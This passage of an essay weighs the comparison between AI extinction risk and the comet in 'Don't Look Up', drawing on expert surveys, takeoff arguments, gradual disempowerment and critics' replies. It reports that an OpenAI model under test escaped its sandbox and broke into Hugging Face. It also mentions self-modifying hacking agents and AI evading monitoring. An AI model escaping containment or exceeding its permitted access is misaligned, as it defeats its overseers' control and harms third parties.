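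People can also take a warning about a comet too seriously, as they did in Paris in 1773. The astronomer Jérôme Lalande had worked out that the pull of the planets could alter a comet's orbit enough for it to hit the Earth, though this was extremely unlikely. He was due to read a paper about it to the Academy of Sciences on 21 April. According to *Comets Which Have Approached Nearest to the Earth*, a chapter of a book from 1877, he never read it, and the title alone started a rumour that a comet would destroy the world on 20 or 21 May. But according to *Lalande* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, he summarised the paper for the Academy without stressing how small the chance was. He soon published the whole paper, but that didn't completely reassure the public.

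The historian Ampollini (2018) argues that the panic led French scholars to discuss, perhaps for the first time, how to explain small probabilities to the public. Lalande had said that a collision was "possible", and Parisians took him to mean that it was likely or even imminent. He and his colleagues began to see that people may react more to the size of a disaster than to its odds, and that a calculation can affect how real a danger seems. McKay's film has no equivalent of the Parisians, because everybody in it who fears the comet is right.

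### Asking AI researchers

Nobody can track a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so Tegmark relied on a survey of AI researchers. He said half of them gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and linked to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had contacted about 4,271 people who published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

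Survey respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5 percent. However, 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, which is probably the source of Tegmark's "half". Another 25 percent gave it zero.

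An extremely bad outcome might be something less than extinction, so AI Impacts also asked some respondents a more direct question. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and another estimated the chance of this happening through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second group's median was higher, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the estimates were clearly rough.

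Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

| What respondents estimated | Answers in 2022 | Median | Mean | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
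| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | Not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The share who put at least a 10 percent chance on an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. On the three direct questions in 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

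"Half of AI researchers" is therefore a generous summary. The 48 percent in 2022 were about 270 people, who answered on the assumption that machines would outperform humans at everything, and most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never replied. Tegmark could fairly have said that nearly half of those who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the larger survey, the share ranged from under two-fifths to about half, depending on the question. His readers would probably have found these figures alarming too.

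The response rate was low, and some people suspect that researchers with strong fears were keener to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that 95 percent of those who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good defence of the 5 percent median, but a weaker one of Tegmark's claim about how many people gave 10 percent or more, because a modest bias in who replied could change that share without moving the median.

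The researchers' disagreement with each other is a bigger problem for the comparison. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 50 percent or more rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022, while a quarter still put it at zero. If astronomers disagreed that much about an asteroid, you would conclude that nobody had calculated its orbit. Tegmark's imaginary asteroid, for which half of all astronomers put the risk at 10 percent or more, already resembles AI much more than it resembles 2024 YR4.

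The wording of a question can also change the answer. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. They suspect that AI experts would be less easily swayed, but warn that the experts in their own survey have no special skill at forecasting. Someone who trains neural networks for a living may never have studied how AI could get out of control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

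More recent panels haven't settled the matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 85 percent. They overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. Its experts gave at most a 25 percent chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, a lower threshold.

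Individuals differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99 percent. The AI scientist Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent, but also that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Climate science is closer to astronomy here. Climate scientists can say roughly how much warming each tonne of carbon causes, give a range, and test it against measurements. They can't calculate the temperature in 2100 the way NASA calculates an orbit, because it depends on how much carbon people emit. Research on AI safety has no comparable way to estimate the chance of extinction, so somebody who doubts a p(doom) of 10 percent isn't making the same mistake as somebody who doubts Mindy's calculation of the comet's orbit. That doesn't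 make the danger small, and a reasonable person might want urgent action even if the true chance were 2 percent.

### Who could stop it, and how

The comet is a natural object, while several companies are deliberately trying to build superintelligence. Climate change is man-made too, but as a by-product of things people want, such as heating and transport. Inaction would therefore have opposite effects in the film and in AI. Everyone in the film dies if people "sit tight and assess", as President Orlean proposes, but if everyone in the AI industry stopped work, they would be safe from superintelligence, because it arrives only if people keep working on it.

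The researchers in the 2023 survey didn't behave much like astronomers watching an asteroid either. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower, 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose faster. The difference is sensible, since a comet offers no benefits and 68 percent of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 70 percent also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which is a little like how astronomers responded to 2024 YR4's 3 percent chance of impact by studying the asteroid more closely.

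If people build superintelligence, their safety depends on alignment, and the film's plot doesn't fit that problem. Tegmark writes that the film's scientists have a "workable plan" for deflecting the comet, but that the plan loses out to gossip and lobbying. Later in the same essay, he admits that alignment researchers, himself included, have "failed to develop a trustworthy plan". More than three years later, in September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that his company still had no plan for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI, said that month that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment.

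The film makes its audience angry because Orlean calls off a rescue that is already under way. Tegmark had no comparable alignment mission to launch in 2023, even if a president had asked for one. His situation is closer to the one that Lubin and Cohen describe for real comets, in which the defence works only if engineers have developed it long beforehand. This is a reasonable argument for the pause he wanted, which was meant to allow time to develop a plan. But the pause corresponds to the years of preparation that McKay left out of his story, not to the nuclear mission.

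The other remedy is to stop, which Shapira thinks makes AI a harder problem than climate change. In his interview with Sirota, he said that people could replace fossil fuels with solar, wind or geothermal power without giving up much, but that AI has no replacement. He has been a software engineer for 20 years and now manages AI that writes his code. He expects everyone to want AI, including armies, and thinks the economy could become 20 times bigger within a decade or so if AI doesn't kill everyone.

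He is right that superintelligence has no obvious substitute, but he overstates the sacrifice his own proposal requires. He told Sirota that today's AI does more good than harm and that he worries about systems a couple of generations ahead. The policy he favours, which he takes from Yudkowsky, is an international treaty and an "off button" that governments could press if AI became too dangerous. Nobody would have to give up the AI that writes Shapira's code. People find it easier to forgo a benefit they have never had than to give up their cars, though this may not be true of investors who have already paid for the next generation of AI.

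Stopping the development of superintelligence is also harder to do piecemeal than cutting emissions. When one country cuts its emissions by a tonne, the world warms slightly less, whatever other countries do. If nine of ten leading AI companies stopped and the tenth went on to build an unaligned superintelligence, the nine would at most have delayed it. But far fewer people would have to agree. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced systems, while cutting emissions involves billions of people's decisions about heating and transport.

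AI resembles the comet more than climate change does in how few people have to act. But climate change is closer to the comet in having a known remedy, which matters more to the film's plot. Governments can already replace much of the world's fossil fuel with technology they know how to build, and their failure to do so faster looks quite like President Orlean's. If they fail to align a superintelligence, it will be partly because no one has worked out how.

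### Sudden or gradual?

Many people who fear superintelligence expect a sudden disaster, and a comet is a good stand-in for that. Tegmark relied on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and he cited a forecasting site where people expected superintelligence to follow artificial general intelligence within a year.

Whether AI takes off like this depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. For example, suppose that an AI system takes a year to double its own ability, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, they take

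1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years

If an AI's ability doubles in the first year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, its ability rises eightfold in 21 months. All the remaining growth happens in the next three months, until it reaches a physical limit. But if the easy improvements run out and each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last, the first five take about 13 years. No one knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and real research would be much less regular than either.

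AI researchers have long been divided on the question. In the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, 54 percent thought a version of the explosion argument had at least about an even chance of being right. In the 2023 survey, the median estimates were a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 percent chance that it would within 30 years. These figures had not changed since 2016. But AI did far less AI research at the time of these surveys than it does now, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, lists AI's ability to speed up that research among the past year's "breathtaking leaps".

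Like the comet, an intelligence explosion would be sudden and, if it went badly, final. But it might give people less warning. Mindy knows the date of the impact six months ahead, and by the end anyone can see the comet in the sky. In the accelerating example above, hardly anything unusual has happened by the halfway point. A public that waited for visible proof would make the same mistake as the people in the film, though the mistake would be more understandable.

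Other researchers expect people to lose control slowly. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their description of several systems in society "each individually moving away from human influence and control". Companies might replace their staff with cheaper AI, voters might get their news from it, and officials might let it draft laws because it is faster. Each choice would make sense to whoever made it, and no machine would have to rebel. Decades later, people might find that their work and votes no longer counted for much and that they had no practical way to regain their influence.

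This loss of human influence would be gradual, so the objection that a comet misrepresents slow problems applies fully here too. There is no day of impact, and politicians can always leave the issue to their successors. The loss may be even harder to notice than global warming, because scientists can measure temperature but there is no agreed measure of human influence. People would also welcome many of the changes. If Sirota is right that the apocalypse will be more like a frog in warming water, his own comet represents it poorly.

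The effects of delay would be different too. As with carbon emissions, each year of delay might make things a little worse, with no obvious moment when it becomes too late. But people who have lost influence over their governments and companies have also lost some of their means of correcting the problem. There could therefore be a point of no return, as with the comet, but people could pass it without noticing because the change is slow.

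AI could also cause smaller disasters before a catastrophic one. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance at 70 percent, and the general public put it at 35 percent. Some forecasters expected such events to push governments into protective rules before anything much worse happened. A comet does no damage before impact that could prompt such rules. In this respect AI is more like climate change, where floods and fires arrive before the worst of the warming but haven't always changed policy.

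The same survey gives some support to Tegmark's view that AI is a more urgent danger than climate change. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median estimate was 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 1, 5 and 10 percent. In the rapid scenario, the experts attributed about two-thirds of all the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

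The worst outcome from AI may well come sooner than the worst outcome from warming. But even assuming rapid progress in AI, the median expert thought a catastrophe by 2050 quite unlikely, including one that wouldn't kill everyone. Climate change is already harming people. Tegmark is right that nothing else would matter after extinction, but that is true of any danger that might kill everyone, including a comet that nobody has discovered. His argument is a reason to work on unlikely disasters, but it isn't evidence of how near this one is.

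The comet fits AI better than it fits climate change if an intelligence explosion happens, but about as poorly if humans lose control of AI gradually. People who make the comparison usually have the explosion in mind, but their listeners may not realize that accepting it means taking a side in a dispute over which is more likely.

### Are people still ignoring the warnings?

When Tegmark compared AI to the asteroid in 2023, he complained that most politicians and journalists wouldn't discuss superintelligence. They were discussing it in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*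 (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his complaint that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Stanciuc reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't accuse them of faking it. He said researchers could see the hazards clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision on their own.

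Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. In the same post, he said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet. His estimate is far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median, even when the panel assumed rapid progress and counted outcomes much less severe than extinction. It is a personal judgement, and nobody can check it the way ESA checked NASA.

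Axios reported that Coxon's post soon had more than 110 million views, and its *Behind the Curtain* later reported 142 million. A view on X may be only a glance, but Dibiasky never reached an audience that large without becoming a joke. Some people did dismiss Hubinger's reply as a public-relations blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale, an accusation that critics of the AI companies often make.

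Axios reports that politicians responded within about a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and his fellow Democrat Don Beyer hoped the warnings would persuade their colleagues to regulate quickly. Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing the following week. Even the Republican Ted Cruz, one of the strongest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary. By 12 September three senators from opposite ends of the debate were backing the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

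This is very different from the White House briefing room in 2023, where reporters laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction. It also differs from the film, in which the president does nothing about the comet until a scandal embarrasses her. Coxon's warning drew support from both parties at a time when Republicans and Democrats agreed on little about the climate.

Lawmakers mostly offered proposals, statements and meetings that week rather than action. Some restrictions on AI predated Coxon's resignation. Forecasting Research Institute notes that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and that on 12 June the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds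 by 2030. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned, but the timing alone doesn't show that the company was responding to the resignation.

The public may also have misunderstood the researchers slightly. Axios points out that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 percent can express extreme uncertainty about a new technology, but to outsiders it sounds like the head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Lalande had a similar problem in 1773, when Parisians mistook the possibility he described for a forecast. But Lalande knew that the odds were tiny, whereas Hubinger meant his number to be alarming, so the public would be right to want an explanation.

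The insiders' beliefs are the hardest part to fit into the film. Isherwell thinks his plan will work, and the officials who reassure the public either believe him or pretend to. Hubinger thinks his industry's work might kill everyone, says so publicly, and stays because he thinks he can help. Stanciuc describes this as a trap, much like the one Tegmark called Moloch. McKay could mock denial by having a comet appear in the sky above the people who denied it, but that joke wouldn't work on someone who already acknowledges the risk and still works in the industry.

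By September 2026, the complaint that nobody listens was inaccurate for AI, as it was for climate change. The comparison works better as a complaint that people listen and then do little, and in that respect AI may be closer to the comet than climate change is. Governments had built up climate treaties, carbon taxes and clean energy subsidies over decades, however inadequate, while senators were only beginning to agree on a federal AI safety law.

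## How have critics of AI extinction warnings answered the comparison?

Few critics of AI extinction warnings have answered the comet comparison directly. The journalist Steven Levy brought up *Don't Look Up* in a WIRED column in March 2023, several weeks before Tegmark's essay, and a book reviewer has since ranked AI below a literal asteroid. Most other critics don't mention the film, but their arguments still bear on the comparison. It fails if superintelligence poses no threat to human survival, and a warning is less convincing if the people who give it profit from the fear.

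### There is no comet

Tegmark aimed the heading "There is no asteroid" at people who think that only brains can be intelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't hold that view, but they don't expect AI to strike like an asteroid either. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and then people have to reorganise their work around them, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign whole buildings.

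Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A computer can beat anyone at chess, but they doubt that one could outperform people by as much at forecasting politics or persuading somebody to act against their own interests. They think people can keep control without perfect alignment, for example by limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and cutting it off when it misbehaves. In their view, many things will go wrong with AI, but there is no single impact to prevent, as there is with a comet, and governments should get better at recovering from failures.

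Tegmark's point about brains and silicon doesn't address this argument, but an incident in the summer of 2026 comes closer to answering it. OpenAI was testing a model in a sealed environment when the model escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No business had adopted the model yet, so the slow spread of AI through the economy gives little protection from a system that can do damage during testing.

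The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, takes a less alarming explanation from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had mistakenly left the model a route to the internet. Staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This suggests that ordinary precautions would have been enough, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

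When CNN asked Coxon after his resignation how AI could lead to extinction, he offered this incident. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. In the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained instead that Coxon had named no project that anyone could shut down, no warning that a manager had ignored and no law that would help. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Forlini and Lorenz wanted evidence of negligence, but such evidence might not explain how an AI system would kill everyone, which is what Ball wanted to know.

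Dibiasky doesn't have to explain how a comet could be catastrophic, since everyone knows what happens when a large one hits a planet. The mechanism usually proposed for AI is Good's intelligence explosion. Axios adds that a misaligned AI that improved itself could make it harder for people to monitor or contain it before it acted against them. Nobody can say exactly what it would do next. People who fear superintelligence often reply that you can be sure a grandmaster will beat you at chess without knowing which moves she will play. That explains why the details are missing, but people are confident the grandmaster will win because she has won many games before, and a superintelligence has no such record.

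In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport describes some of the earlier steps, though he doubts that they lead to extinction. An AI agent, he writes, is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents, and OpenAI found no severe incident in tens of millions of records of the agents' work. Newport worries about a rarer kind, which companies equip with hacking tools and leave running for days without most safety checks. He adds that the companies are reportedly letting these agents change parts of their own code.

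That sounds like an early form of the self-improvement Good described. Newport's doubt therefore depends on his judgement that language models are too uneven and limited to take self-improvement very far. He may be right, but earlier judgements like this have not held up well. Harkness (2023) compared a language model to a student who memorises common Greek words and passes the exam without understanding any of them. Three years later, models of the same general type were writing software and breaking into other companies' systems.

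Some sceptics go much further than Newport. In a review of a book about people who try to prevent catastrophes, The Spectator Australia (2025) listed disasters it considered far more likely than AI to destroy the planet, "even asteroid strike" among them. Objects the size of the film's comet hit Earth about once in 100 million years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is about one in a million. To rank AI below that, you would have to be more than 99.9999 percent sure that AI won't kill everyone in the same period. Narayanan and Kapoor have good arguments, but nobody knows enough about a new technology to be that confident.

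Ball says that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent "seems plucked out of thin air". But anyone who says there is no comet is also making an estimate, one close to zero, and hasn't calculated it either.

### The alarm serves the industry

Levy's column, *How to Start an AI Panic*, was about a presentation to a roomful of influential people on how AI might wipe out humanity. The speakers were Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against the harms of social media and AI. The event reminded Levy of films such as *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists try to alert an inattentive public, and the comparison made the speakers look theatrical. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* also criticized the pair's claims, objecting that they had turned 81 survey answers into "half of all AI researchers".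 But Harris and Raskin weren't selling AI, so their taste for drama isn't evidence about AI companies.

Critics suspect AI companies of several motives. Harkness thought entrepreneurs wanted to look responsible because governments were considering regulation. Ball suggests that alarm may help sell AI, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette companies whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with risks that may arise one day.

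If Kayser-Bril is right, the film is a poor guide to AI. Isherwell wants people to forget that the comet is dangerous, but on Kayser-Bril's account, his counterpart in AI would pay to publicize the scientists' warnings.

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley has spent years presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work no one else can understand, and has come to believe this itself. He doesn't think Coxon and Hubinger are lying, but he thinks this image of engineers leaves journalists not knowing what to ask when one predicts doom, or when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicts the end of disease. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god."

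Ball is right about the interviewers, and a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks doesn't make Hinton an authority on extinction. But Ball doesn't show that the industry imposed the story. His own list of people who told it early includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, and Yudkowsky, who wants the companies to stop. Ball says the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", which leaves open whether the danger exists.

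One way to test the charge that extinction warnings are marketing is to check whether the people with the most to sell spread the fear. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written about two years after ChatGPT appeared, reviewed statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

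Sam Altman's warnings softened as his company, OpenAI, grew. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but in 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety rules on AI developers. Their opposition would be odd if they had raised the alarm to get rules that only large companies could afford.

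The evidence has become more mixed since then. Axios reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going badly wrong at 25 percent, and that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Investors might take the post as proof that the product is powerful, or they might hesitate to buy shares in a company whose head of alignment says it has no plan for superintelligence. Coxon is harder for the cynics to explain, because he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned.

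Many people who believe in the danger are also fierce critics of the AI companies. Tegmark and Yudkowsky want to halt the companies' most advanced work. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, stayed out of the big technology companies and still warns of extinction. David Sirota told Shapira that he didn't fully trust what the industry says about AI replacing workers, because it is telling investors a story. But he thought the warnings about superintelligence deserved attention.

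Each side also uses money to explain the other's mistakes. Tegmark quotes Upton Sinclair's line that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and notes that most AI researchers get money, directly or indirectly, from the big technology companies. He also offers kinder explanations, such as the difficulty of fearing something you have never experienced. If a salary can lead researchers to either exaggerate or overlook the danger, knowing who pays them won't tell you how big the danger is.

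### The villain is BASH

Many people who reject the comparison of AI to an asteroid would still accept a comparison of AI executives to Isherwell, the film's businessman. Isherwell wasn't originally an AI executive, and two commentators wrote about him months before ChatGPT came out. DiLillo (2022), in *Mark Rylance in ‘Don’t Look Up’ Reminds Us of These Billionaires*, traced him to several real people and said that his company, BASH, dooms the planet through "a combination of greed and total incompetence". Harper, in Mother Jones, took him as a warning against letting businesses and politicians, instead of scientists, lead the response to threats to the species.

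In the video he showed Sirota, Shapira cast the AI companies in that role. In one clip, a speaker accuses their chief executives of playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race without our permission". In another, someone asks what will keep AI within bounds and is told, "I have enormous faith we'll figure it out". Shapira puts his own p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 50 percent. He objects to what these companies are building, not to business in general, and told Sirota that he was probably to Sirota's right on economics.

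Sirota objects to their power. He told Shapira that the concentration of wealth and power is the central problem in American life, and that other forces have to balance it, as trade unions did in the mid-twentieth century. He would probably distrust BASH even if the comet were harmless. The summary of his 2023 conversation with Tegmark on Lever Time mentions only a "(small!) probability" that AI becomes the Terminator, but the episode still covers the question of why private interests are rushing ahead.

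People who doubt the extinction warnings make much the same accusation, usually without mentioning Isherwell. Newport doesn't believe that language-model agents can become superintelligent on their own. But he finds it outrageous that Anthropic's researchers keep building something they say could kill everyone, whether or not they are right. He thinks the companies could drop the riskiest agents at almost no cost, since their customers don't need them. He suspects that the people in charge see themselves as prophets of a new age, which sounds very like Isherwell.

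Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who rejects the extinction scenario, has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

This is consistent, because a man who fires a gun at a crowd, believing it loaded, has done something terrible even if it turns out to be empty. The companies would answer that they are trying to make AI safe and that a rival would build it anyway. Still, critics who cast the companies as BASH need much less evidence than Tegmark does. They only have to show that the executives believe in the danger, and several executives have said they do.

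Casting AI companies as Isherwell is also imperfect, because he didn't make the comet, whereas they are making AI. This makes them look worse than he does, but it also makes a comet a bad symbol for AI. Ball complains that people already talk about AI as if nobody were responsible for it. News reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", and Amodei discussed AI agents as though they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. A comet is a natural phenomenon too, so people who compare AI to one may be helping the companies they want to blame.

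Isherwell also never warns anybody. An essay in The Spectator Australia says that hearing about the danger of AI from the people who build it is "like being warned of the Flood by Jehovah". Executives who dismiss the danger are more like Isherwell than Amodei is. Huang said he had never once worried about the technology, and his company has grown enormously rich from it. Musk resembles both Isherwell and the people who warn about the comet. He runs an AI company, but Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that AI will hit people "like an asteroid", and TIME reports that he sees a 20 percent chance of annihilation.

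Anyone who compares AI companies to BASH should also be careful about the remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose rules that would limit powerful AI to a few approved developers, because such rules concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers' competence. Sirota ought to share that worry, since a badly written safety law could give a company like BASH sole control of the technology.

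### The warning distracts from present harms

Ball thinks AI urgently needs new laws, but his reasons are fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine elections, not extinction. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who says talk of existential threats may be a convenient smokescreen for these dangers, even if nobody intends it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, believes that constant attention to the end of the world has already made the situation worse. Lewis, in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, thinks the real problems are how to share the wealth and leisure that AI creates and how to help people move to new jobs.

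The objection is most convincing as a point about limited time. Legislatures pass few laws about technology, and senators who spend a morning on superintelligence have less time to address fraud. Forlini also reports that Lorenz worries vague fear will produce "terrible policy".

Tegmark's reply, that nobody should ignore a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change, makes the film's own subject the lesser problem. It also works only for people who already believe superintelligence is a real danger, since anyone who thinks it is a fantasy will think time spent on it is wasted. The distraction objection is therefore mostly the "no comet" argument again, with the added claim that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. In experiments described in the next section, reading about extinction didn't make people less concerned about present harms.

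Sirota gave a more practical reply, telling Shapira that people could take their pick of reasons to pause the building of data centres: the environment, energy, jobs or human survival. Somebody who doesn't believe in existential risk may still support a pause to avoid higher electricity bills. Cheng (2026), in *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, also wants to move past the argument over extinction and ask why nobody is overseeing the companies that build the models. An inspector who could enter an AI laboratory might find careless security, which would matter to both Ball and Tegmark.

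The overlap has limits, because a treaty against superintelligence would do nothing about deepfakes and a copyright law wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. Shapira accepted Sirota's list of reasons but insisted that the existential ones were much bigger.

Climate change is one of the present harms, because data centres use a lot of electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. It estimated that this electricity use emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, counting all data centres, not just those that run AI. That is roughly half a percent of the world's fossil emissions. By the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide, these emissions add less than a ten-thousandth of a degree Celsius each year.

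AI is a small part of the climate problem for now, though a fast-growing one, and a new data centre can badly strain the local grid. People who worry about the climate have good reason to want clean power for data centres, but much less reason to treat AI as a problem on the scale of coal or cars.

### Disagreement or denial?

Viewers of *Don't Look Up* know the comet is real because they watch Mindy work out its orbit. Everyone who doubts him is wrong, so the audience can ask what is wrong with the doubters without considering whether they are right. People who compare AI to the comet treat the danger from AI as equally certain. Tegmark writes about "superintelligence denial" among experts, and a reader who accepts the phrase has already agreed that those experts are mistaken. Robinson did something similar when he said the film's bad reviews could have appeared in it.

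Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) objects that being able to imagine something terrible doesn't mean it will happen. The size of the disaster makes it easy to forget this. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, a 10 percent chance of it amounts to 800 million deaths on average, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Both are worth preventing, but no sensible government would respond to them in the same way. Picturing a comet makes the 8 billion deaths vivid but doesn't help anyone estimate the probability. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the unspoken assumptions behind existential risk from AI. They want less attention paid to the worst possible outcome and more to how people actually build AI into society, since any future AI will grow out of those conditions.

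The comparison is also unfair to people who take AI seriously without expecting extinction, because they aren't ignoring the danger. The security expert Schneier signed the 2023 statement that put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he didn't think AI could wipe out humanity. He had understood the statement to describe a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Newport doesn't expect superintelligence, but he wants to stop the most dangerous agents now.

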